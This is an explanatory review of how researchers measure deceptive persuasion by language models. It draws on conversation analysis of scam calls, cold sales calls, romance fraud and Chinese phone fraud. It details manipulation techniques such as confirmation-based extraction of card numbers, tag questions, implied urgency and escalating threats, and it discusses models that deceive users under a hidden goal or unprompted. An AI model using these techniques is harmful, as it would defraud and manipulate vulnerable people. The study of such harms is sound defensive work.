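# Measuring Deceptive Persuasion in Live Conversation

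## What deceptive persuasion is and how conversation is studied

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Deceptive persuasion works by getting the person to believe something false, as a telephone fraudster does. Language models can now hold long, natural conversations, so AI developers and regulators want to know how well a model could deceive people this way and how to measure it. Many tests score a single piece of text, but a scam call runs through dozens of exchanges, so researchers also draw on conversation analysis, which studies recorded talk turn by turn to find how people use it to get things done.

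Suppose a man phones a retired woman, gives his first name and asks if she has a minute to talk about her bank card. He asks whether she recognises a payment to an electrical shop, and she says no. She asks if he is from the bank, and he replies that she is right to be careful and should never give anyone her PIN. They talk for a while about how common fraud has become. He asks where she keeps her savings, and remarks that some people move theirs to a separate account while the bank looks into a strange payment. She wonders aloud if she should do that. He says the choice is hers, and when she decides to go ahead, he reads out an account number. She moves £9,000 into the account, which belongs to him.

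None of his individual turns is plainly false. He asks questions, gives sound advice about PINs, makes conversation and leaves the decision to her. He never says that he works for the bank or that her savings are in danger, but he means her to believe both, and she does by the time she pays.

The woman is the target, the person the persuader tries to influence. A turn is one speaker's contribution before the other speaks, and a sequence is a run of turns organised around one action, such as a request and the response to it. The chat about fraud built rapport, a sense of mutual attention and goodwill. Her question about the bank was a small act of resistance, which is anything a target says or does to refuse, delay or question a request. Moving the money was compliance, which means doing what the persuader asks, as distinct from believing what the persuader says.

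### Manipulation, deception and coercion

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. They set aside exploitation, which means taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is influence that the target could in theory resist. Its honest form, rational persuasion, gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Its dishonest form, manipulation, takes advantage of mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) built a test on this scheme in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

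Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Both papers treat it as a special case of manipulation, which doesn't require falsehood. For example, a persuader can exploit a person's guilt using only true statements.

Whether the bank call counts as deception depends on how deception is defined. El-Sayed and colleagues first describe it as instilling false beliefs in the listener, which fits the call. They later describe it as successfully claiming that false things are true, and by that definition the caller did nothing deceptive, because he claimed almost nothing. Anyone who scores a transcript sentence by sentence is in effect using the narrower definition. EU law leans towards the broader one. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cite a consumer-law ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate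 information may mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

Coercion, unlike manipulation, is overt. The coercer forcibly narrows the target's choices by offering an "irresistible incentive", typically a threat of physical harm. Telephone fraud is harder to classify. A caller who threatens a target with arrest sounds coercive, but he has no power to arrest anyone, and the threat works only if the target believes it. It seems best to call this deception that the target experiences as coercion. El-Sayed and colleagues reach a similar classification by excluding coercion by physical force from their study but listing threats among the manipulative strategies a model can use.

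In practice, honest and dishonest persuasion mix. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body. Rapport can serve either kind, since people are more receptive to those they trust, whether the argument is sound or deceptive. Conversation also carries two dangers that a leaflet doesn't, because the persuader can adjust to each reply and can move the target in steps too small to notice.

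### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Manipulation can harm people in two ways. Process harm is the wrong done to someone by bypassing their reasoning, even if nothing else follows. Outcome harm is the person ending up worse off, perhaps through lost savings or damaged health. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, manipulation always involves process harm and may also cause outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still cause outcome harm. For example, someone given excellent reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal may not know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

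El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process because outcomes depend heavily on circumstances, and because people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than that a given result is bad. Advice to count calories, for example, helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight. Akbulut and colleagues add that before releasing a model, a developer can reliably observe the model's behaviour but not its consequences, which have not happened yet.

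EU law puts the weight elsewhere. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans certain manipulative AI systems, and the Commission's guidelines break the ban into four conditions that must all hold:

- Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
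- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide as they otherwise would not have.
- The distorted behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act as defining harmful manipulation primarily through its outcomes. This is slightly loose, since the technique and the distortion are also conditions, but outcomes do decide the hard cases. In the guidelines' own examples, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking and security training that tricks staff with mock phishing messages both bypass people's reasoning, but they fall outside the ban because significant harm is unlikely.

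Two features of the Act help explain the threshold. The Act follows the logic of product safety law, which is concerned with the damage a product is likely to do. A breach of Article 5 also carries the Act's heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission gives this as its reason for reading the bans narrowly. Manipulation below the threshold may still break other rules. EU consumer law, for example, does not require significant harm. If an AI system had made the bank call, the call would very probably have met all four conditions. The guidelines mention a chatbot that offers fraudulent products and another that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam.

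Nobody yet knows how courts will apply any of this, and the guidelines do not bind them. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the enforcement rules and noted that member states had little practical experience to draw on.

### How conversation analysts read talk

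Definitions of manipulation describe what to look for in a conversation but are much less help with where to look. Conversation analysts start from the observation that turns come in pairs. *Adjacency pair* (2025), in the Encyclopedia of Terminology for Conversation Analysis and Interactional Linguistics, defines the basic unit as two turns by different speakers that are tightly linked by convention, such as a greeting and a return greeting, or an offer and its acceptance. Once someone produces the first part, the second is due, and people notice if it doesn't come. A stranger who asks a question therefore puts the other person under a mild obligation to answer.

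First parts also carry assumptions. *What Does "Resistance" Actually Look Like?* (Humă, Joyce and Raymond, 2023), a review of research on how people resist one another in recorded talk, points out that an opening turn often presupposes who the speakers are to each other and what each knows. This explains much of the bank call. When the man asks whether the woman recognises a payment, he presupposes that the payment exists and that he can see it. Her "no" answers the question but doesn't challenge either assumption. To challenge them, she would have had to do something other than answer.

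For most first parts, such as requests and invitations, one kind of response completes the action under way. Analysts call this the preferred response. Granting a request or accepting an invitation is preferred, while a refusal stops the action and is dispreferred. These terms describe the structure of talk, not what anyone privately wants. Preferred responses tend to be quick and simple. Speakers are answerable for dispreferred ones, so these tend to come late, after a pause or a "well", and with reasons attached.

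So resistance usually starts before anyone says no. Humă and colleagues collect its early forms. The simplest is silence when an answer is due. A bare "mm hm" can also be resistance, because it acknowledges the turn without giving the expected answer. Speakers can also resist through repair, which Healey, Hough and colleagues define in *Negotiating shared understanding* as detecting and responding to problems with speaking, hearing or understanding. Repair takes priority over whatever else is going on, so if the woman had asked "sorry, which payment?", she would have put off her own answer and obliged the caller to supply one. Such moments are not always resistance, since people do mishear. Analysts do not count every refusal as resistance either. They have mostly kept the label for responses that the other speaker treats as resistance, for instance by pressing for a different answer, or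 that obstruct the institutional business in hand.

That caution comes from a general rule of the method, the next-turn proof procedure. Analysts should support their reading of a turn with the next speaker's response, so they don't have to guess what anyone was thinking. *Next-turn proof procedure* (van Burgsteden, 2023) gives the example of a speaker who says "beautiful day out isn't it?", which could be a request for confirmation or an invitation to share an opinion. The other speaker replies "Yeh it's just gorgeous". The "yeh" confirms and the rest offers a matching opinion, so the reply is evidence that the second speaker heard both.

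"Proof" is too strong a word, as van Burgsteden concedes. A turn has a meaning even if nobody replies, and some replies are deliberately evasive. In a rape trial she cites, the defence lawyer suggests to the witness that she knew the defendant was interested in her. After more than a second's silence, the witness says only that the defendant had asked how she had been. Her reply neither confirms nor denies the suggestion, and is a poor guide to how she understood the question. In such cases, analysts need other evidence, such as how speakers use the same device across many recordings.

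This limit matters more in the study of deception, because the next turn is evidence of how the target took the caller's words but can never establish what the caller knew. A worried reply from the woman would show that she was treating the man as her bank. The call is a fraud because of who owns the account, which is a fact outside the recording. Conversation analysts can find the point at which a target begins to act on a false belief, but they need another source to know that the belief is false.

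By using recorded talk, the method also shows how compliance develops over time, which laboratory research has tended to overlook. Humă and colleagues object that the classic experiments on obedience and conformity, by Stanley Milgram and Solomon Asch, reduced compliance to a single yes-or-no choice at one moment. They cite research on parents and children in which a child told to do something objects, delays, starts and finally does it, all within one sequence, most of which would be lost if only the final act were recorded.

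### Four things a test might measure

Someone testing a model for deceptive persuasion could record the techniques it uses, the beliefs that change, the actions people take, or the harm they suffer. These measures can easily give different results. A caller may use many techniques on a target who believes none of the story. A target may also believe the story without paying, or pay despite doubting it, just to end the call. And if the woman's bank had frozen the transfer, she would have complied fully without losing her savings.

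Akbulut and colleagues call two of the quantities propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques. They compute it as the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Efficacy is how far a conversation with the model changes what people believe or do. To measure changes in belief, they have participants rate their position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. To measure effects on action, they look at whether people will, for example, sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment. Propensity and efficacy are proxies for process harm and outcome harm, respectively.

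Both proxies have gaps. The eight cues omit misrepresenting one's identity, which the bank call depends on and which El-Sayed and colleagues included in their longer list. A rater would find little to mark in that call except the caller's question about the payment, which comes close to an appeal to fear. Akbulut and colleagues use the term "persuasive" efficacy because a participant may change their mind for good reasons, after hearing an honest argument. A shift in belief is therefore evidence of manipulation only alongside evidence of how the model produced it. They did not measure real harm, since researchers cannot ethically inflict it. In their experiments, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so measuring one cannot replace measuring the other.

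### Who is doing the deceiving

A fraudster might have a model draft his lines and then make the call himself. He might instead instruct the model to talk to the target directly and manipulate them. Or a company might give a model an ordinary goal, such as selling a subscription, and the model might deceive customers without being told to.

Akbulut and colleagues do not study the case where a model ghost-writes for a person. Their "explicit steering" condition, in which the prompt tells the model to use manipulative cues, imitates a fraudster who has a model make the call. Accordingly, King (2026) presents the work as research on misuse in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study. A "non-explicit" condition is closer to a model that deceives without being asked, because the prompt gives the model a hidden goal but tells it not to deceive or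 invent misinformation. The imitation is still imperfect, since a person chose to hide the goal.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a system can manipulate people without any human intending it. It may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because raters favor answers that use them. The ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the developer took suitable precautions, and the same may be true of a model's factual errors.

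The definition of deception includes the word "deliberately", which is easy to apply to the caller but hard to apply to a model, because nobody can tell by inspecting a model whether it acted deliberately. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative outputs by how they are likely to affect people, regardless of intent. A tester can similarly ask whether false beliefs turn up repeatedly and whether they serve the goal the model was pursuing.

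Which quantity matters most depends on the threat. If the concern is a model that deceives unprompted, it is the model's propensity to deceive under ordinary instructions. That propensity is nearly irrelevant if the concern is a fraud ring using a model, because the ring will write its own instructions. In that case, the important measures are whether the model follows those instructions and how many targets then pay.

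## Recorded calls: how trust is built and doubts are handled

Few recordings exist of telephone fraudsters talking to real victims. In many countries, recording a call is legal only if both parties agree, and asking a fraudster for permission would make him wary, as Sahin, Relieu and Francillon (2017) point out in *Using chatbots against voice spam*. Researchers have therefore studied the nearest material they can get: ordinary sales calls, spam calls answered by a machine, written messages that fraud victims kept, and the taped calls of corrupt energy traders.

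### Earning the right to go on

An unsolicited caller has a few seconds to explain who is calling, reach the right person and give a reason for staying on the line. *The anatomy of first-time and subsequent business-to-business ‘cold’ calls* (Humă and Stokoe, 2020) analyses how salespeople do this in 150 recorded calls from three British companies that supply printers and telephone systems. Receptionists answered 117 of the calls. These were legitimate sales calls, but a fraudster has to solve the same problems.

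In 32 of the 41 first-time calls, salespeople introduced themselves as if the listener already knew them. One said "It's Kathryn calling from Ladybird", which is how people speak to acquaintances. Sales handbooks recommend building rapport early, and this looks like an attempt to do so. Humă and Stokoe doubt that it works. People normally fit an introduction to what the listener knows, so a stranger who uses the familiar form breaks a norm. The form has also become typical of cold calls, and it may be as likely to make a listener wary as to build rapport.

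Kathryn also left no gaps in her speech. In a single turn she returned the greeting, gave her name, took an audible breath to avoid being interrupted, and asked for the person who dealt with printing. The person who answered had no natural place to ask who she was, and began working out which colleague Kathryn needed.

Salespeople were bolder when they called a company again. One gave no name and asked for "Waqar", as a friend or regular contact might. This implied that he had a right to speak to Waqar and discouraged questions about why he was calling. The receptionist could not check the implied claim on the spot, and neither could the analysts, who had only the recording.

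Callers also need a warrant for their questions, which gives the other person a reason to answer. One saleswoman told a school that the county council had appointed her company as its preferred supplier. She then asked when the school's copier contract would expire, who the current supplier was and how many machines it had. The school employee declined to name the supplier but answered the other two questions. In another call, the salesperson established no such link, and the other person refused to give the expiry date. Two calls cannot prove that the warrant made the difference.

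Each thing the target grants can justify the next request. Once someone has agreed to stay in touch, asking for a name and an email address is reasonable. The caller can then present a later call as a follow-up. In one follow-up call, the saleswoman reminded a Mr Gupta that he had planned to discuss her company with his colleagues, and asked for a meeting. When he did not answer at once, she kept adding to her question, first offering help and then suggesting a looser date, until he agreed. Anyone who scored only first-time calls would record no meetings, although the salespeople had collected much of what they needed to ask for one.

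### What callers do when the target cannot hear

Lenny is a set of sixteen recorded messages in the voice of an elderly man, which people use to answer spam calls. Many cold callers have talked to it for minutes at a time. Here the human is the persuader and the machine is the target, the reverse of the usual roles. Lenny has no speech recognition. The software waits for 1.55 seconds of silence after the caller speaks, then plays the next message, always in the same order. After the sixteenth it goes back to the fifth.

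Sahin and colleagues transcribed 200 of the 487 calls that the owner of one Lenny server had published. Callers stayed on the line for 10 minutes and 13 seconds on average. In just 11 calls, about 5%, the caller said he was talking to a recording or an automated system.

Both figures probably overstate how convincing Lenny is, partly because the owner chose which calls to publish. In the server's log of 19,402 calls, 78% lasted less than two minutes, often because of a forwarding fault or because no human caller came on the line. The 4,094 longer calls averaged 5.6 minutes. The 5% also leaves out anyone who guessed the truth and hung up without mentioning it. Scammers made 59 of the 200 calls, and 89% of them hung up without a proper goodbye. Sahin and colleagues suggest that they gave up because Lenny would not follow instructions, but some may have realised what they were talking to.

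Even so, it is remarkable that sixteen fixed messages held so many callers for so long. Much of the explanation lies in the second message, an apology that Lenny can barely hear. Relieu, Sahin and Francillon (2019), in *Lenny the bot as a resource for sequential analysis*, examined what callers do next. Together with the earlier transcripts, their examples show a typical course:

1. The caller greets Lenny, gives a name and often asks a question, such as whether Lenny is the person responsible for the electricity bill.
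2. The software plays the message about not hearing. This calls for repair, so any question the caller asked has to wait.
3. The caller accepts the job and tries again, sometimes louder, but rarely repeats everything. One caller dropped her "how are you" and added a check that Lenny could hear her. Others repeated only a yes-or-no question.
4. The software plays a "yes". It fits whatever yes-or-no question the caller has just asked.
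5. The caller treats the trouble as over and the question as answered, and moves on to the reason for the call.

In one call, the caller asked for someone by name. After the hearing trouble he repeated the name, and Lenny's "yes" both ended the repair and wrongly confirmed that Lenny was that person. In another call, the message played while the line was still crackling, before the caller had spoken. He took it as a sign of a bad connection and asked a checking question. When he heard nothing, he asked again more loudly, and the "yes" satisfied him.

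Callers thus fix the problem and advance the call at the same time. Most seem to follow a script of questions. A yes-or-no question is quick to repeat, and once it is answered, the caller can speak again. These habits keep the caller in control when the target is human, but they also let a recording pass as a willing customer. The method occasionally fails, as when one caller asked whether Lenny had a security system, would not accept an enthusiastic "yes", and asked twice more.

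A caller who speaks louder for Lenny's benefit is already treating him as someone who can hear. Relieu and colleagues conclude that the exchange helps put Lenny's humanity "beyond any doubt", but that is too strong, because some callers came to doubt it.

Lenny's messages never change, so analysts can compare how different callers respond to exactly the same turn, which they cannot do with human targets. However, Lenny is a recording, so it cannot be persuaded and has no money to lose. The calls are good evidence of how persuaders treat a confused target, but they cannot show what makes a target comply. The callers also had their own reasons to carry on. Two who recognised the recording remarked that they were still getting paid.

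### How suspicion arises and is settled

The software ran through its messages more than once in 72% of the transcribed calls, so many callers heard the same anecdotes twice. Some attributed the repetition to Lenny himself. Seven thought he had dementia or tried to reach his nurse, and four asked whether he was playing a prank. Dementia was easy to believe because Lenny hesitates, restarts his sentences and sounds old, so mishearing and repetition seemed consistent with his age.

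Callers who finally decided that Lenny was a recording had to reinterpret everything they had taken for answers, and they no longer had anyone to sell to. One caller complained of having talked to a recording for five minutes, though the call had lasted eighteen. Another stopped selling and spent more than twenty minutes testing the machine with repeated phrases.

Suspicion can also fade. In an experiment that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel published in 1967, ten students asked a supposed trainee counsellor yes-or-no questions about a personal problem, and the answers came from a table of random numbers. The students generally heard the answers as advice. Contradictory answers made some of them suspicious, but the suspicion faded if the next answers happened to make sense. A fraudster may therefore not need to disprove a target's suspicion if a few plausible turns are enough to make it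 fade.

People who are suspicious before a conversation starts can mistake ordinary features of speech for signs of a bot. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, an AI system that telephones businesses to make bookings. A technology news site later published a recording of what it thought was Duplex reserving a table at a restaurant. Online commenters cited a pause of a second and a half and the caller's abruptness as proof that it was a machine, but the caller turned out to be human.

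Reading meaning into a pause can also harm honest people. Phone identity checks tend to rely on the assumption that a genuine customer answers promptly and fluently, so a person who stammers can seem like a risk. STAMMA, a British charity for people who stammer, gives the example of a customer who gets through and then "blocks" on a word, so no sound comes out. Staff often hang up, thinking it is a bad connection or a nuisance call.

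Experimental evidence on stammering and credibility is more mixed. In *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer*, Maras, Park and colleagues (2025) had mock jurors each watch one of 30 witnesses, half of whom stammered. Witnesses who stammered were rated as less confident but more likeable and trustworthy. The two groups' ratings differed when taken together, but no single rating differed significantly. Jurors found witnesses more credible when they had a better opinion of the witness's speech, and some said they had mistaken hesitation for uncertainty until they learned about the stammer. In a further experiment with a single witness, jurors who knew about his stammer rated his trustworthiness at 5.11 out of 10, compared with 4.55 among those who did not.

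Listeners seem to interpret a hesitation according to what they think is causing it. Jurors could watch a witness for several minutes, whereas a bank employee may have only a few seconds of silence to go on. A test that counted pauses and false starts as signs of deception, or of doubt in a target, would misread hesitations that have other causes, as the employee who hangs up does.

### Answering doubts in advance

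Fraudsters often deal with suspicion before the target expresses it. Carter (2024), in *The Language of Romance Crimes*, found many examples of this in 71 extracts from 30 romance frauds, in which a criminal fakes a relationship to get money. The extracts are from written messages rather than calls. Carter selected them to illustrate the stages of the crime, so they show how the techniques work but not how common they are.

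Some fraudsters raise the subject of fraud themselves. One, whom Carter calls Dan, warned his target, Peggy, to be careful online. He said that a woman had stopped talking to him when he refused to give her more money. Peggy replied that a man on another website had asked her for £10,000 for a hospital operation. By the end, they were talking as fellow targets of fraud. Peggy's reply is useful evidence because it shows how she took the warning. Many of the other extracts contain only the fraudster's words, and an analyst who already knows they come from a criminal can easily find strategy in every line.

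Other fraudsters seem harmless because they admit to weaknesses. They say they are new to online dating, widowed, or hurt by a former partner. A man who volunteers this does not sound like a schemer, and the target may feel responsible for his feelings. When a woman called Julie asked whether they could take things slowly, "Peter" agreed and added that he hoped she would not hurt him. She had asked in order to protect herself, but his reply gave her a reason to protect him too. His message is unremarkable on its own, and its effect depends on the turn before it.

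In romance fraud, as in genuine courtship, rapport grows through mutual disclosure. Both people talk about their work, families and fears, and someone who refused would seem odd. Carter argues that this similarity makes romance fraud hard to spot. It also makes rapport weak evidence of fraud. The fraudster differs from a genuine partner in how he later uses what he has said and learned.

That use can be slow. One pair in the collection, "Avery" and "Mandy", interacted more than 14,000 times in six months, and another pair more than 88,000 times in eleven months. In *Inside Romance Frauds*, a short article on the first case, Carter traces how Avery prepared his requests. He posed as a boxing promoter and talked about large contracts, large bets and the need to spend money before making any. A rater who saw only these early messages would see a man describing his job. Nine days later he asked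 for £6,000 towards an unexpected bill at a port, referring back to what he had told her. In what Carter calls "set up and drip-feed", the fraudster states false facts before anything depends on them, then relies on them when he wants money.

Avery handled later doubts by discrediting the people who raised them. Mandy told him that her family and friends were horrified that she had sent him £6,000. Two minutes later he answered that friends are jealous and that listening to them would leave her lonely forever. The fraud eventually cost her £60,000.

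Some targets resist. A woman called Viv refused to talk about love until she and "Stuart" had met. He never responded to her refusal, and the relationship ended without him getting any money.

### Trust among the Enron traders

The largest collection of conversations recorded during a crime comes from Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Its traders had created artificial power shortages in California to push up prices, and they needed people in other organisations to trust them. US investigations led to the release of more than 500 of their phone calls in 2005, according to The Conversation's *The fraudsters’ playbook*. In *Trust, Discourse, and Corporate Corruption*, Fuoli, Nix and colleagues (2026) used the calls to develop a framework for how speakers manage trust.

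The University of Birmingham's *Forensic linguistics reveals the playbook of trust* summarises the framework's five kinds of move as bond, build, confide, probe and repair. Bonding creates an emotional connection, often by listening in a friendly, supportive way. Building gives the other person reasons for trust, such as boasts about competence. Confiding includes sharing privileged information. "Repair" here means mending damaged trust, not dealing with trouble in hearing or understanding.

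Enron's traders devoted a larger share of their talk to managing trust than outsiders did. Neuroscience News' *Forensic Linguists Map the Language of Corruption* reports that bonding was the most common kind of move. The traders also confided significantly more often than outsiders, who did most of the probing. When trust was in danger, the traders mainly justified themselves or shifted the blame, and they rarely apologised. Unlike an apology, a justification lets both sides carry on as before without anyone conceding that something went wrong.

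The traders seem to offer reassurance and the outsiders to test it, much as in the romance frauds. But the comparison is between the two sides of the same calls, and a trader with an honest proposal might also do more of the bonding. Counts of moves also don't show which ones won anyone's trust. The outsiders were not all necessarily deceived either, since the traders misled some clients and officials but recruited other people as knowing accomplices.

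## Recorded calls: how requests, urgency and threats produce compliance

A fraudster who has won some trust still has to get the target to act, for example by reading out a card number or moving money. Giving a direct order can make the target question his right to give it. In *Confirm Not Command*, Carter (2023) analysed telephone calls between fraudsters and victims to find out how callers gain and keep compliance without causing alarm.

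### Confirming instead of obeying

Carter treats compliance as gradual. The caller establishes a relationship, grooms the victim and creates an expectation that the victim, having started, will follow through. The caller copies the norms of ordinary conversation throughout, so the victim sees no danger and no reason to leave.

Callers can gain compliance by asking people to confirm information, as Carter describes in the BBC's *5 communication tricks scammers use to lure you in*. The caller goes through personal details he already has, and the target confirms them one by one. His knowledge makes him credible. He soon asks for the security number on the target's card, and the target gives it without question.

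As Humă and colleagues point out, orders and questions both give the listener a choice. Someone told to read out her address has to decide whether to obey, and therefore whether the caller is entitled to ask, while someone asked if she still lives at a particular address only has to decide whether that is true. If it is, refusing to say so would seem odd, because the caller plainly knows already. When the caller then asks for her security number, it sounds like one more detail to confirm. But the caller does not know the number, so by answering she discloses it.

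A caller can also tie someone to a false story by getting them to confirm a true fact. *You are in Trouble!* (Chen, 2020), a study of mobile-phone fraud in China, describes a call in which a man claiming to work for Beijing's disease control centre told a woman about an illegal sale of face masks. She said she knew nothing about it. He then read out an identity number and asked if it was hers. When she confirmed it, he told her that she had broken the emergency health regulations, and she began to panic. The offence was invented, but confirming her real identity number seemed to connect her to it.

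Other callers in Chen's recordings gave plenty of orders, and some of their targets paid, so none of this proves that confirming works better than commanding. Carter's analysis does explain how a call that never sounds wrong can still end badly, and she doubts that current public advice on fraud protects people well. She recommends habits to the BBC's audience that do not depend on feeling suspicious, such as talking to somebody before making any decision and telling every caller, "I just don't buy over the phone."

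### How small agreements prepare for larger ones

Judith Tabron, a researcher at Hofstra University, transcribed calls posted on YouTube in which scammers posed as US tax officials and said the police were on their way. She described the calls' recurring features in *Language Properties Of Phone Scammers* (Tabron, 2016), a talk at the Black Hat security conference. One was the polar tag question, a short yes-or-no question such as "okay?" at the end of a statement or instruction. Infosecurity Magazine's *How to Use Linguistic Forensics to Detect Phone Scammers* reports her view that these questions imply that "yes" is the only answer.

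The tag turns a statement, which needs no reply, into a question whose preferred response is "yes". The early instructions can be so trivial that hardly anyone refuses. *Using Forensic Linguistics to Fight Phone Fraud*, an article by Pindrop, which sells fraud detection, gives the example of asking someone to turn off the television. According to Pindrop, the caller can also use the question as a test, because a target who goes along with it is ready for the next step. By the time the caller mentions money, the target has agreed many times and would have to explain what has changed in order to refuse.

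Tag questions are also common in honest talk, and they often fail. Humă's (2018) doctoral thesis on cold calls, *The interactional organisation of initial business-to-business sales calls with prospective clients*, describes a saleswoman who wanted to email a school about photocopiers. The head teacher said there would be no purpose because the school had a long contract, and pressed her with a tag, "So, okay?" She replied that he would want prices when the contract expired, adding her own tag, "wouldn't he?" He agreed, saying "yeah" while she was still speaking, but he still refused her offer. He told her the school needed no reminder and thanked her to end the call.

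Whether the target can see what an agreement will lead to seems to matter more. *Persuasive Conduct* (Humă, Stokoe and Sikveland, 2018) examined 153 cold calls in which salespeople wanted a meeting. Before asking for one, they gave accounts that got the other person to go along with them without revealing the coming request. According to Loughborough University's *Tricks cold callers use to keep you hanging on* (2018), they first got the person to agree to the idea of a meeting.

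Some salespeople never asked for the meeting. In one call from Humă's thesis, a saleswoman told a man called Walter that his colleague Eva had advised her to schedule a meeting with him, then immediately asked if he was free in December or January. He said January was more likely, because he would be on holiday for much of December. The question about dates was his first real chance to respond, and by answering it he accepted the meeting. Another salesperson asked to "reschedule" a meeting from the year before, which implied that the other person had already agreed to one.

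Humă found this method only in calls where the salesperson claimed earlier contact with the company, and it relied heavily on that claim. The saleswoman was being efficient if Eva had really suggested the meeting, but the same words would have been deceptive if Eva had not.

### Urgency that callers state and urgency they build in

Some callers state urgency outright. In one of Chen's recordings, a man posing as a police officer told the target to contact a supposed payments authority and raised his pitch sharply on the words for "now must immediately".

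Others describe a situation in which the target will want to hurry. Carter gives the BBC the example of a person who believes they are buying their dream car at a remarkable price. The seller says, calmly and politely, that a transporter will take the car "as soon as payment is received." He doesn't set a deadline or tell the buyer to rush, but the buyer can work out that the car won't be sent until they pay. Carter says this kind of urgency "feels like it comes from you."

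In another example, the target receives a WhatsApp message from an unknown number. The sender claims to be the target's child and says that their phone is broken, they are in trouble and they need money. Parents become afraid without further prompting and fill in most of the story themselves, so the fraudster does not need to know anyone's name.

A seller can also create urgency by going silent. If he promises someone an item and then stops replying, the buyer wonders whether it has gone to someone else or their money is stuck. When the seller reappears, the buyer may be eager to do whatever completes the sale.

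A test that searched for words such as "now", "immediately" and "hurry" would catch the fake police officer. It would miss the car seller unless its list included "as soon as", which also appears in many honest messages about delivery. It would find nothing in a silence, and it would flag a real bank that has spotted a fraud and wants its customer to ring at once.

A person reading the whole conversation could do better by asking what the target thinks will happen if they wait, and how they came to think so. The car seller's message would then count as false urgency, one of the cues Akbulut and colleagues used. But only a rater who knew there was no car could mark it with confidence.

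Victims' accounts suggest that urgency also undermines attempts to check what the scammer says. In research with scam victims, the British consumer organisation Which? found that fraudsters pushed people into paying mainly by creating an overwhelming sense of urgency and coaching them past their bank's warnings. Many victims had questioned the scammer or tried to run checks, but these efforts did not protect them once they believed the story. Such accounts depend on memory, but they show how urgent the situation felt, which a transcript may not.

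### Threats in Chinese phone fraud

Carter's fraudsters avoid causing alarm, while many of Chen's try to cause panic. These findings are compatible because a person can be terrified of arrest without suspecting the caller posing as an officer who warns her about it. Her fear may even make the caller seem more important as a way out of the situation.

Chen collected 20 recordings that Chinese news media had released to warn the public. They total 6,340 seconds and average a little over five minutes each. The caller posed as a police officer in 14 of them and as a prosecutor, a telephone company employee or a gang leader in the other six.

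Two raters identified the threats and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found 335 threatening clauses, or about one every 19 seconds. They classed 69 of these as direct, such as telling a woman that the chief procurator was coming to arrest her. The other 266, or 79.4%, were indirect, a broad category that included telling the same woman that she would certainly have to come in. The share of indirect threats therefore depends heavily on what the raters counted as indirect. Chen reports that callers relied on indirect threats early in a call and turned to direct ones when they needed to force compliance.

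Chen draws on earlier research on threats at family mealtimes, which found that they have a conditional structure. The speaker will bring about something bad if the listener does not do something, or does not stop doing it. The listener can avoid this only by doing what the speaker wants. In one of Chen's cases, in which the target lost 500,000 yuan, a fake police officer used an "if-then" threat when the target began to doubt him and hesitate. He grew louder on the words for arrest on a criminal charge. It now seemed that the target would be punished for doubting him.

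Callers also made threats without saying "if". One asked a man whether he would come in and confess or wait for a police car to fetch him, and spoke faster when giving the second option. By choosing either one, the man would have accepted that he was a suspect.

Repetition appears most clearly in a call about money laundering. The caller told a woman that criminals had moved 2.18 million yuan through a bank card in her name. She denied it and asked to go to the police station to prove her innocence, which would have exposed the fraud. To stop her from checking his story, he made increasingly harsh threats. He first said that the chief procurator was coming to arrest her. When she asked again, he said, more loudly, that officers would arrest her immediately. When she asked a third time, crying, he said he would have her taken to jail now. She later told him that she believed him.

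Interruption can serve the same purpose. A woman who had already sent money asked a caller why she couldn't reach him the day before. He said he had been out catching accomplices. She began another question, but he cut her off, and several turns passed before she could ask about her money. Infosecurity Magazine lists interruptions and putting off questions among the features Tabron found, and Macquarie University's *Tricks used by phone scammers exposed in new study* describes scammers talking over victims to avoid questions.

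Chen used acoustic software to measure pitch and loudness in the threatening clauses. About 27% of their 3,948 syllables had raised pitch and 34% had increased loudness, often both at once. But everyone stresses some words this way, and pitch also distinguishes words in Chinese. Without the same measurements from honest calls, the percentages cannot show that the fraudsters were unusually forceful.

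Some of the pressure came from the way fraudsters organised the work. One group that Chinese police brought back from Indonesia had three teams. The first posed as customer service staff, told targets that someone had misused their identity, and passed them to fake police officers. The officers told them they were involved in a serious crime and passed them to a fake prosecutor, who told them where to send their money.

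A caller who posed as a gang leader also worked in stages. He told the target that someone had paid the gang to take revenge on him, checked whether the target hoped to avoid this by paying, and then used more violent language. According to Chen, such callers ask for money only once the target sounds afraid. In a similar call, the target eventually thanked the man who had threatened him.

### Blocks, stalls and how salespeople answer them

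Sales calls usually show resistance more fully than fraud recordings do, because most people who receive a sales call do not want what the caller is selling. Humă and Stokoe (2023), in *Resistance in business-to-business “cold” sales calls*, examined 159 such calls and identified two ways people resist a meeting. They distinguish blocks, which reject the salesperson's move and work towards ending the call, from stalls, which delay a sale but leave it possible.

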